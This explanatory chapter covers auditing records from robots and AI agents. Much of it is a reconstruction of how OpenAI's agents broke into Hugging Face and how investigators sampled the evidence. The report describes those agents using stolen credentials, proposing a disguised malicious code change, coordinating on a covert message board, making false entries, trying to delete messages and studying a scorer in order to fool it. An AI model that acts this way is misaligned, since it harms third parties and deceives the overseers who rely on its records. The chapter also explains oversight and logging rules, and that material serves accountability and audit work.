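When a machine uploads its records, there are two copies to secure, the one on the machine and the uploaded one. A lawsuit against Tesla shows what can happen to each. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

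Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had packed video and other data into one file and sent it to Tesla's servers. It then deleted its own copy. The file was directly relevant to what Autopilot had detected before the crash, but Tesla said for years that it did not have the data.

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. The plaintiffs hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who examined a copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer. According to *The Washington Post*, the hacker recovered the crash data and found evidence that the car had uploaded it. Tesla then located the file on its servers. Its lawyers described the company's handling of the data as clumsy but not deliberate.

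In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one third responsible for the crash and the driver two thirds. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

Investigators could not safely rely on either copy alone. Those who secured only the car would have found no crash file in its directory, and those who relied on Tesla's servers had to accept the company's statement that they held no such file. The trace of the upload showed that a second copy should exist and who should have it. The robot's operator should therefore save the server's list of received files along with the files themselves, and compare it with the robot's list of sent files. If an outside party may later dispute the findings, someone other than the operator should hold a copy of both.

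### One clock and one timeline

The robot's log records it crossing the boundary at 14:20:02, but the door controller registered its tag at the exit at 14:23:50. If both timestamps are correct, the robot was outside almost four minutes before the controller registered its tag, and an auditor might suspect that the logged position was false or that a person was carrying the tag.

The robot's clock is probably right, since its 14:00 file reached the monitor on time. To check the controller's clock, the auditor looks for earlier events that both systems recorded. The robot passed an inner door at 09:12:05 by its own clock and 09:15:40 by the controller's, a difference of 215 seconds. Four hours later the difference was 223 seconds, so the controller's clock gains about 2 seconds an hour. By the time of the exit it was about 225 seconds fast:

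14:23:50 − 225 s = 14:20:05

The two records now agree to within 3 seconds. If such matches are accurate to about 2 seconds either way, the auditor can't tell which of two events a second apart came first, and the timeline should mark their order as unknown.

| Corrected time | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 14:19:31–14:20:00 | The log has no lines | Recorded gap, cause unknown |
| 14:20:02 | The robot's position crosses the boundary | Recorded by the robot |
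| 14:20:05 | The tag passes the exit | Recorded by the door controller |
| About 14:20 | The robot drove out under its own power | Inferred: wheel speeds match the motor commands |
| 14:21:10 | The wireless connection ends | Recorded by the access point |
| 14:41:17 | The last line, with the battery at 38% | Recorded by the robot |
| After 14:41:17 | Somebody switched the robot off | Inferred: a crash of its software would also fit |

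The last column prevents a common error, in which people later treat an inference in the timeline as an observation. The Air France 447 investigators drew a wrong conclusion about the pilots' display mode from correct messages. A label with the reasoning behind it would let a later reader find that kind of mistake without redoing the whole analysis.

An auditor can check the log for completeness by counting its lines. From 14:00:00 to 14:41:17, a robot that writes one line a second should write 2,478 lines. The file has 2,448, so 30 are missing, all just before the exit. The hash chain is unbroken across the gap, which suggests that the logging program paused and that nobody deleted lines. But someone with full control of the robot could have rebuilt the chain after deleting them.

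### Comparing explanations

A piece of evidence helps to choose between explanations only if they predict it differently. The auditor of the robot has three to compare:

| Evidence | Damaged map | New destination from the task server | Person plugged into the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speeds match motor commands | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Task server shows no new destination | Expected | Surprising | Expected |
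| Map on the robot puts the charger in the car park | Expected | Coincidence | Possible, if the person changed the map |
| 30 missing lines before the exit | Unexplained | Unexplained | Expected |

The first row rules out somebody carrying the robot away but doesn't help to choose among these three. The second row is strong evidence. Suppose the damaged map and the new destination were equally likely at first, and the task server fails to log one instruction in 100. The probability of the damaged map, compared with the new destination alone, is then:

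1 / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 99%

This figure compares only two explanations, so it is easy to misuse. We would also expect an empty task log if the person with a cable was responsible, so the missing instruction does not make that explanation less likely.

To decide between the two remaining explanations, the auditor needs a record that would differ depending on which one is true. A backup from 2:00 that morning already contains the faulty map, so nobody had to change it at 14:19. The robot was fully charged when it left its charger and did not need to return until just before 14:20, which explains why it behaved normally all morning.

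The auditor can now report that the robot most likely drove out because its map placed the charger in the car park. The report should add that the records don't show what damaged the map, why the log paused for 30 seconds, or how the robot came to be switched off. Someone could still have taken advantage of the faulty map, and the camera footage is the obvious thing to check next.

### Auditing 1,300 AI agents

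An AI agent can leave far more evidence than a robot. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits.

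One of the team's two main sources was a copy of the message board that the agents had set up inside OpenAI's Artifactory store. The area of the store that held the board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters the agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of files. After grouping the fragments, the team counted more than 70,000 messages and files from the main period. The team and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million entries and found no sign that they were deliberate messages.

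The other source was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. The team could check one source against the other, much as the robot's auditor compared the log with the door controller.

The investigators had an incomplete record. OpenAI saved the old Artifactory storage when it took the system offline on 5 July, but the investigators saw no messages and only one transcript from before the replacement system started on 6 July. The copy of the later board dates from 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the system that they could feasibly have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues found attempts to delete messages but no successful ones, and consider it unlikely that agents had materially changed the board, although they had no transcripts from 19 July to check this.

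In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had produced false entries, all small in scale as far as the team could tell.

### Why the choice of transcripts mattered

On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems or of the weaknesses the agents used.

Searching the logs for known signs of an attack is a sensible way to find out how a break-in worked, but a bad way to find out how many agents took part or what the others were doing. If investigators choose agents because they attacked Hugging Face, nearly all the agents they examine will have attacked Hugging Face. The search also tends to miss an agent that organised the work without touching the target, or one that used a method nobody had discovered yet, because investigators have to know the signs in advance.

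To test how much was missing from its transcripts, the team took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team could find the writers of only three of those in the transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and found six. The sample was small, so three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated the share at roughly 30% after allowing for writers that the search had missed.

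The investigators had therefore been studying less than half of the attack. OpenAI had earlier said that a broader set would take much longer to assemble, and the team had agreed to go ahead without one. After the test, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from the main period. It selected them with a plain text search for the board's location, so a transcript now qualified if it showed contact with the board, whatever the agent did afterwards. About 180 were already in the first set.

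With the new set, the team could calculate proportions. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Among the 533 active on the board as the attack began to grow quickly, over 90% took part. The team could also see who had written and who had read nearly any message, which corrected some misreadings. For example, the team had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name.

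The new selection can also miss agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and the search could find only those that touched the main board. An agent that cheated alone or used one of the smaller channels would not appear unless the first search had caught it. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages within Artifactory, and its scans suggest that only a small minority of the relevant communication took place elsewhere. The proportions above still describe agents that found the board, and are little evidence about the rest.

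### Reconstructing the times

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for the actions in between, so the team could not tell which agent had an idea first or who was reacting to whom.

Agents sometimes saw the real time, for instance when they asked the computer for the date or received a dated reply from a web server. The team used these moments as fixed points and spaced the entries between them evenly in time. If an agent saw 12:00 at entry 100 and 12:10 at entry 120, entry 105 gets the time 12:02:30. The method assumes that every entry took equally long, so its estimates can be off by minutes. If entry 103 was a command that ran for eight minutes, entry 105 happened after 12:08.

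To measure the errors, the team hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat understates the method's errors because known times tend to cluster, which usually gives a hidden one a close neighbour.

OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were fixed points, and the team's times for these were right to within a few seconds. The other ten lay between fixed points, and the team's estimates were right to within a few minutes. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because all ten estimates could easily be good even if a fifth of the estimates in the whole timeline were badly wrong. Wijk and colleagues accept that times near the start or end of a transcript may be off by hours. Their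 timeline is therefore reliable for the order of the main events, but not for deciding which of two agents acted first when they acted a minute apart.

### What a sample of 100 can show

With the final set, the team took another 100 random messages and looked for the action that had written each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found an agent that had probably written the message but not the action itself, and for one it found nobody. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so one of the smaller counts must be off by one.)

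Suppose first that every message had led to an agent in the set. If a share *m* of all messages came from agents outside it, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of these is (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the sample leaves reasonably possible:

(1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 3%

If there are no misses in *n* checks, the missing share is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. One miss in 100 checks raises the limit from about 3% to about 4.7%. This fits the team's conclusion that agents in its set wrote well over 95% of the messages, although the sample alone would not support "well over".

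The transcripts contain a smaller share of the activity, because many are incomplete. Some stop early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's computer environment reset. The team estimates this share at a bit over 90%. Seven messages had no exact match, which is compatible with up to about 13% of the activity being missing, so 90% is a fair estimate but not a minimum. A separate calculation, based on how long the resets lasted, found that they led to the loss of 3–4% of the agents' activity.

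These percentages are shares of messages, not of agents, and they don't measure importance. The board held about 63,000 ordinary messages, and 4.7% of those is almost 3,000, any of which could have been very important. An agent that read the board but never wrote on it could not appear in the sample. The team would have had to trace 3,000 messages without a miss to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

The robot's operator can use the same method with much less work. The auditor picks 100 passages at random from the door controller's log for the past month and looks for each in the robot's files. If all 100 are there, the robot's log is missing fewer than about 3% of its door passages. It may still be missing events that happen away from doors.

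### When AI agents do the reading

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. One person would need about 65 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens each. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and used an estimated $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided.

The team ran twelve searches, each for one kind of behaviour. In each search, the model went through every transcript, picked out relevant entries and rated them from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries, along with some random ones, and wrote up the results. The search for agents that had considered warning a human about the hacking returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real.

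The analysis agents sometimes made large errors. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the false entries, and a search designed to find them still missed some. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later described the agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

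The investigators also worry about bias, because the model's analyses tended to reflect the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team had a second analysis agent review the case, its review suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

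About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a reason to distrust the model's own analysis of the attack. The team saw no clear case of the model lying in that analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed one. Asking the same model for a second opinion helps little, because both opinions can fail in the same way.

AI analysis is still useful despite these problems. The alternative was to read a tiny fraction of the material, and the team says the work would otherwise have been infeasible in the time it had. The findings the team could check against something outside the model, such as the exact times from OpenAI or the text of the board, deserve more trust than those it could not, such as counts of motives. Auditors could measure these problems by planting known events in some transcripts and counting how many the analysis finds, using a model from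 another developer, and reading random passages themselves instead of only the ones the AI selects.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face, the target of the attack, had to investigate without the agents' reasoning and, at first, without knowing whose agents they were. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary of what it recovered: about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, or about 160 actions an hour.

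noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* shows that the daily count varied widely, from 1,130 actions on 13 July to 7,677 on 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, so the total overstates how much the agents achieved.

The best source was the attacking agents' own logs. The agents had taken over a third party's rented computing environment and used it as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while shutting the agents out. Investigators matched the log entries to commands, then compared them with Hugging Face's platform logs, which the agents had not written. They also used an AI model to decipher most of the commands that the agents had encrypted.

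Hugging Face says these are only the actions it could recover. It had some of the logs from that base and does not estimate how much is missing. Without a full list of the agents' actions, it could not draw a random sample of them.

The company believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, and it labelled this an inference. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' chains of thought, reached a somewhat different conclusion. They found that many of the agents thought their tasks were impossible and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An AI classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts was the main motive for about 30%. The team did not check the classification carefully, and the two motives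 overlap. Platform logs could hardly have shown the difference, because an agent with either motive would open much the same files.

### Matching two companies' records

Three details connected the two investigations on 20 July: the stolen credentials, the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and an account that both companies had found on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.

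Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. Stolen credentials can pass from one attacker to another, and OpenAI says only that the credential match made a connection possible. The name of an internal server is much stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have little reason to use it. Together, the server name and the shared storage account made coincidence very unlikely.

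Merging the timelines takes more care. OpenAI dates the new message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the main one to about 23:00. They also describe a smaller board that agents had started some hours earlier, so both times are probably right. A second discrepancy is harder to explain. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates Hugging Face's first recovered command with full control of the outside base to 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI lists agents first running their own code on another company's platform at 08:30. The two entries may refer to different events, or one company may have lacked the earlier records. A joint timeline should show both times with their sources, rather than an average, and leave the question open.

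Agreement between the published reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had seen the outside investigators' report and based its own partly on their work. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report, and both were published on the same day.

### Who chose the questions

Independent air accident investigators decide for themselves what to examine, but here OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. They did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how OpenAI had handled the incident. The later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope.

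The team also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it even for its own researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it commented on the report's emphasis and tone. It also limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, called the result "not exactly a complete study". It cited the short visits and the reliance on AI, and argued that an investigation is not truly independent if the company being investigated has the final say on much of what is examined.

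METR's own account is more favourable, though METR concedes much of this. The team took no payment apart from the computing credits. It found the nine OpenAI researchers it spoke with forthcoming, and on the third visit it received a nearly complete set of transcripts. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

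The criticism is strongest on scope. The evidence on the seven questions is good, and OpenAI's willingness to replace the first set of transcripts made it much better. But an auditor who is not allowed to ask how training produced the behaviour can describe a departure in detail and still be unable to say whether it will happen again. METR itself had called for investigations into the root causes of such incidents a few weeks earlier, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported.

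In October 2026, METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The following month, OpenAI announced new assessments by METR and three other organisations, noting that METR's would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

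## What operators must record, report and keep

The robot's audit relied on records that happened to survive, such as a door log that lasts 30 days and camera footage that lasts three. Laws and standards can require such records, but most of them impose only one or two of four separate duties:

- To *record* is to write an entry when something happens.
- To *transmit* is to send that entry to a receiver elsewhere.
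- To *retain* is to keep it for a set time.
- To *report* is to tell an authority about an incident.

An operator that fulfils only some of its duties to record, report and keep logs can still lack evidence that an auditor needs. If the robot's operator deletes each hourly file after a week, an auditor who starts on the eighth day will not find the first day's files, even if the robot recorded and transmitted them correctly.

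The table compares two European Union (EU) laws, two standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, the UN's aviation agency), a UN vehicle regulation and two American state laws, as of December 2026.

| Rule | Covers | Content | Interval or deadline | Retention | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | High-risk AI systems | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | None set | At least 6 months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
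| EU Machinery Regulation | New machinery | Changes to safety software; for some autonomous machines, data on safety decisions | None set | 5 years for software changes, 1 year for decisions | 20 January 2027 |
| ICAO aircraft tracking | Airliners over 45.5 tonnes with more than 19 seats, on ocean routes | Position | 15 minutes | No fixed period | November 2018 |
| ICAO distress tracking | Aircraft over 27 tonnes that entered service from 2024 | Position while in distress | 1 minute | No fixed period | January 2025 |
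| UN Regulation 157 | Cars with automated lane keeping | Changes of control, emergency manoeuvres, collisions | At each event | Left to national law | January 2021 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | Description of a critical safety incident | 15 days | None set for logs | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Description of a critical safety incident | 72 hours | None set for logs | January 2027 |

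### The EU AI Act and its postponed logs

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that keeps certain products safe and AI for listed uses, such as deciding who gets credit. The loan-assessing model from the discussion of chains of thought would be high-risk, but working on its own does not make a coding agent high-risk.

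*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must help identify risks and major modifications, and help the provider (the company that develops or sells the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor how it works. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, it leaves the choice of events largely to the provider. It doesn't set an interval, require anyone to transmit the log, or mention protection against tampering.

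*Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so a provider that never receives the logs has none to keep. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers can keep selling new units of an exempt model, so a unit bought in 2029 may lack the required log. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

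Two unfinished standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it and links it to the Act. Once the EU has formally recognised a European standard of this kind, companies that follow it can presume they comply with the articles it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the end of 2026 as the target for the European standards. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed both as under development in July.

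VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. Under that draft, a system would make entries during routine operation, when an automatic check runs and when a person intervenes. The required contents are mostly details of errors, including their codes, severity, retries and recovery steps. Those entries might not help much with the inspection robot, because it followed its damaged map correctly and may never have registered an error.

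### What will apply to the robot

The 2026 amendment also stopped the AI Act's logging articles from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The amendment's list of articles to carry over includes Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so it doesn't guarantee that a robot's operator, as opposed to its manufacturer, will have to keep logs for six months.

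The new requirements will cover the robot only if its AI counts as high-risk. AI that stops the robot when a person steps in front of it clearly has a safety function, while AI that only makes the route more efficient does not. But the definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people, so navigation software that could send the robot into traffic might or might not be covered.

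The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. It mainly binds manufacturers and does not affect robots already in use by then. New machinery must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. It must also keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload.

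Machines that change their behaviour through learning and work with some autonomy must meet three further requirements. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, which is close to a legal ban on leaving either. It must be possible to correct the machines at any time to keep them safe. They must also record data on their safety software's decisions, which must remain available for a year.

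These records would probably show that somebody had installed a different map on the robot, if the map counts as part of the configuration. They might show nothing if a storage fault damaged the map. The regulation does not require a continuous record of position, so the required logs might not show when the robot left or where it went.

The provision on supervision could have mattered more. Where relevant, a mobile machine that works autonomously must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person follow it remotely and stop it. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but must get an alert about any dangerous or unforeseen situation. The machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive.

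A robot that sends nothing between hourly files could hardly meet this requirement. If losing the connection counts as making the function inactive, a compliant robot would have stopped when its wireless connection ended at 14:21:10, 68 seconds after it crossed the boundary. At 1 metre a second, it would have been about 70 metres outside. A rule that stops the machine when its supervisor loses contact would have limited this departure better than any rule about logs.

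### Positions from aircraft, events from cars

After the loss of flight MH370, Inmarsat shortened the timer for its satellite check-ins, and ICAO adopted two tracking standards that mainly require aircraft to transmit their positions. Under the first standard, an airline must receive an automatic position report at least every 15 minutes while a large airliner is over the ocean, unless air traffic controllers already get its position that often. The airline must have a procedure for keeping the data to help search and rescue, but the standard doesn't set a retention period.

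The duty applies only to the parts of a flight where the airline plans to fly over such areas. MH370's planned route to Beijing did not cross the southern Indian Ocean, so the standard would not have required tracking there. Many airlines track whole flights anyway, but the reports stop if the equipment that sends them loses power or someone switches it off.

Distress tracking is harder to defeat. The aircraft must automatically start transmitting at least once a minute when it detects distress, and must be able to continue if it loses electrical power. Typical triggers are an extreme attitude or speed, an imminent collision with the ground and the loss of thrust from all engines. A controlled turn away from the planned route is not a typical trigger, so the system might not have transmitted for most of MH370's flight. It should have started when the second engine ran out of fuel. At cruising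 speed, a position no more than a minute old would have located the aircraft to within about 14 km.

The inspection robot could use both methods, though neither would record why it went outdoors. Reports every 15 minutes would place it indoors at 14:15 and, if the connection still worked, outdoors at 14:30. If crossing the boundary counted as distress, the robot would also transmit at 14:20:02 and 14:21:02, and both messages would get through before it lost its wireless connection.

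UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep to their lane and control their speed without the driver's constant attention. Each car must have a recorder that logs when the automated system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry contains the event, the reason if there is one, and the date and time to within a second. The regulation doesn't require the recorder to store the car's position or send anything to a central monitor.

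The recorder must resist tampering and remain readable after a serious crash. When it is full, the newest entry replaces the oldest. According to the regulation, one country specified room for 2,500 entries to cover about six months of use, or roughly 14 a day.

This record is meant to establish whether the person or the software was driving. A similar recorder in the robot would show that automatic mode was on at 14:20, which would make it unlikely that somebody was steering by remote control. It would not show that the robot had left the building, because driving through a door changes neither the mode nor the driver.

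The newer UN Regulation 160, in force since September 2021, requires crash recorders that save values such as speed and braking for the five seconds before an impact. Such a recorder would not have saved any data in the robot's case, because the robot did not hit anything. A draft regulation on automated driving systems, which a UN working party approved in January 2026, goes beyond recording by requiring manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems.

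### When the reporting clock starts

Incident-reporting laws require a developer to tell an authority what happened, usually in a few paragraphs. California's SB 53 requires the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies as a reportable incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not require the developer to keep logs or attach them to the report. The developer must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

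California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident, and New York's 72 hours also depend on when the developer becomes aware of it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents got in on 11 July 2026, and OpenAI made the connection nine days later, on 20 July. A 15-day limit would have ended on 4 August, 24 days after the breach, and a 72-hour limit on 23 July, 12 days after it. Better detection could have saved up to nine days, one more than cutting California's deadline to a week.

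SB 53 may not cover this intrusion. All but one of its incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents produced false entries, but a developer could dispute how much they increased that risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI fits the case better because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

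For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the AI Act sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents, with shorter limits of 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Machinery Regulation must also reflect this article by August 2028. The robot's night in the car park is unlikely to count as a serious incident, because the robot didn't hurt anyone or damage anything.

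The robot's operator may have to report under privacy law instead. If the robot stored images of staff, losing control of it for a night could be a personal data breach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of such a breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Encrypted storage would make that exception much easier to claim.

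Meeting these deadlines does not ensure that evidence survives. An operator who waits until a 15-day report is due to start collecting records will be too late to get the car park camera's footage.

### The ethical black box

The ethical black box, a flight recorder for robots, would be a more complete record. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed it in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. They also thought the public was unlikely to trust robots without one. Winfield, Jirotka and others published a draft open standard for social robots in 2022, but the proposal is not a general legal requirement.

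The important addition is a record of decisions. The inspection robot's recorder could store the current destination, the source of that destination, the map version and the route the robot chose. An auditor could then see that the robot was driving to its charger and that its map placed the charger in the car park. If the recorder had its own power and software, it might also cover the 30 seconds before the exit, when the ordinary log paused.

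| Record | When did the robot leave? | Why? | What did it do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events under Article 12 | Known if the provider chose to log boundary crossings | Known if the log includes the map and destination | Only the chosen events |
| Logs under the Machinery Regulation | Probably unknown | May reveal a change of software or map | Probably unknown |
| Position every 15 minutes | Between 14:15 and 14:30, if the connection holds | Unknown | Rough route, if the connection holds |
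| Position every minute after an alarm | 14:20:02 | Unknown | One more position, then nothing without a connection |
| Events as in UN Regulation 157 | Unknown | Remote steering unlikely | Changes of mode and collisions |
| Ethical black box | 14:20:02 | The map and destination behind the decision | Full record until the power goes off |

Even the black box would not show what had damaged the map. It would also have been in the car park with the robot all night, so it would not have helped anyone find the robot.

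The proposal works best for software that has identifiable decisions to record. If a robot uses one large neural network to turn camera images directly into motor commands, it may not store a destination or list of options. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is the chain of thought, which may leave out what caused the decision.

Outside the high-risk categories, logging by agents is still mostly a matter of good practice. In an international statement on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability and traceable identity in their ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They describe governance of such systems as only beginning to emerge.

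### Privacy, secrecy and cost

A robot that records its surroundings all day also records the people who work there. A year of its files could show when each employee arrived, whom they met and how often they took a break. An agent's transcript may contain private emails or medical details. EU privacy law limits how long an organisation may keep such personal data. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act set a six-month minimum for keeping logs unless data protection law provides otherwise, so the minimum does not justify keeping everything.

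Companies also worry about trade secrets. A full transcript can reveal an agent's standing instructions, a client's code or reasoning that a competitor could use to train its own model.

The cost of storage depends heavily on what the operator keeps. The robot's plain log takes up 8.6 MB a day, or about 1.6 GB over six months, and costs almost nothing to store. Video at 2 megabits a second would take up 21.6 GB a day, or about 4 TB over six months, so a fleet of 1,000 robots would need about 4,000 TB. Reviewing the records can cost more than storing them, but a duty to keep records doesn't require anyone to review them.

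*Selective retention* reduces cost and intrusion. The operator might keep full records for a week, then only hourly summaries and the full records around each alarm. This loses evidence that nobody recognized as important at the time. An anomaly detector like the one that missed 59% of events on a spacecraft mission would leave most anomalies without a full record. The robot's map may also have been damaged weeks before the damage caused a departure, and the entries from the day it was damaged would have looked routine. A small random sample of full records would help an auditor estimate how often problems went unnoticed, but it would probably not include the day the map was damaged.

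*Restricted access* keeps the data but limits who can use them. Under the Machinery Regulation, records of software changes and safety decisions are already kept only to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. This protects employees from snooping by managers and manufacturers from competitors, but the rule gives injured people and insurers no right to the records. In the lawsuit over the Key Largo crash, Tesla said for years that it did not have the file, which shows the danger of letting the company involved control access.

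A neutral custodian could hold the records and release them under agreed conditions. If the records contain trade secrets, outside investigators can read them on the company's premises, as METR's team did at OpenAI. The investigators see most of the evidence, but readers of their published summary cannot check it against that evidence.

*Storing a hash in place of content* lets an operator delete a sensitive record and keep only its hash. Anyone with the hash can check whether a copy produced later matches the original. If no copy survives, the hash shows only that the operator once held some record, and an auditor can't use it to find out what the record said, such as whether the robot hit anyone.

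A plain hash may not protect privacy either. Suppose a log line contains only a known time and the robot's position to the nearest 10 cm, in a building that measures 100 by 50 metres. There are 1,000 × 500 = 500,000 possible positions, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in about a second and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each line before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret. But the operator then has to keep that number, because without it nobody can use the hash to verify a copy of the line later.

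These methods work better together than separately. The robot's operator could keep positions, map versions and decisions for six months, delete video after a few days unless there is an alarm, and deposit hashes of the records and the video with an outside party. Somebody must also be able to stop the deletion as soon as a robot goes missing. When staff first realised that the robot might be gone, at 15:27 on the day it left, the camera footage was still almost three days from deletion.
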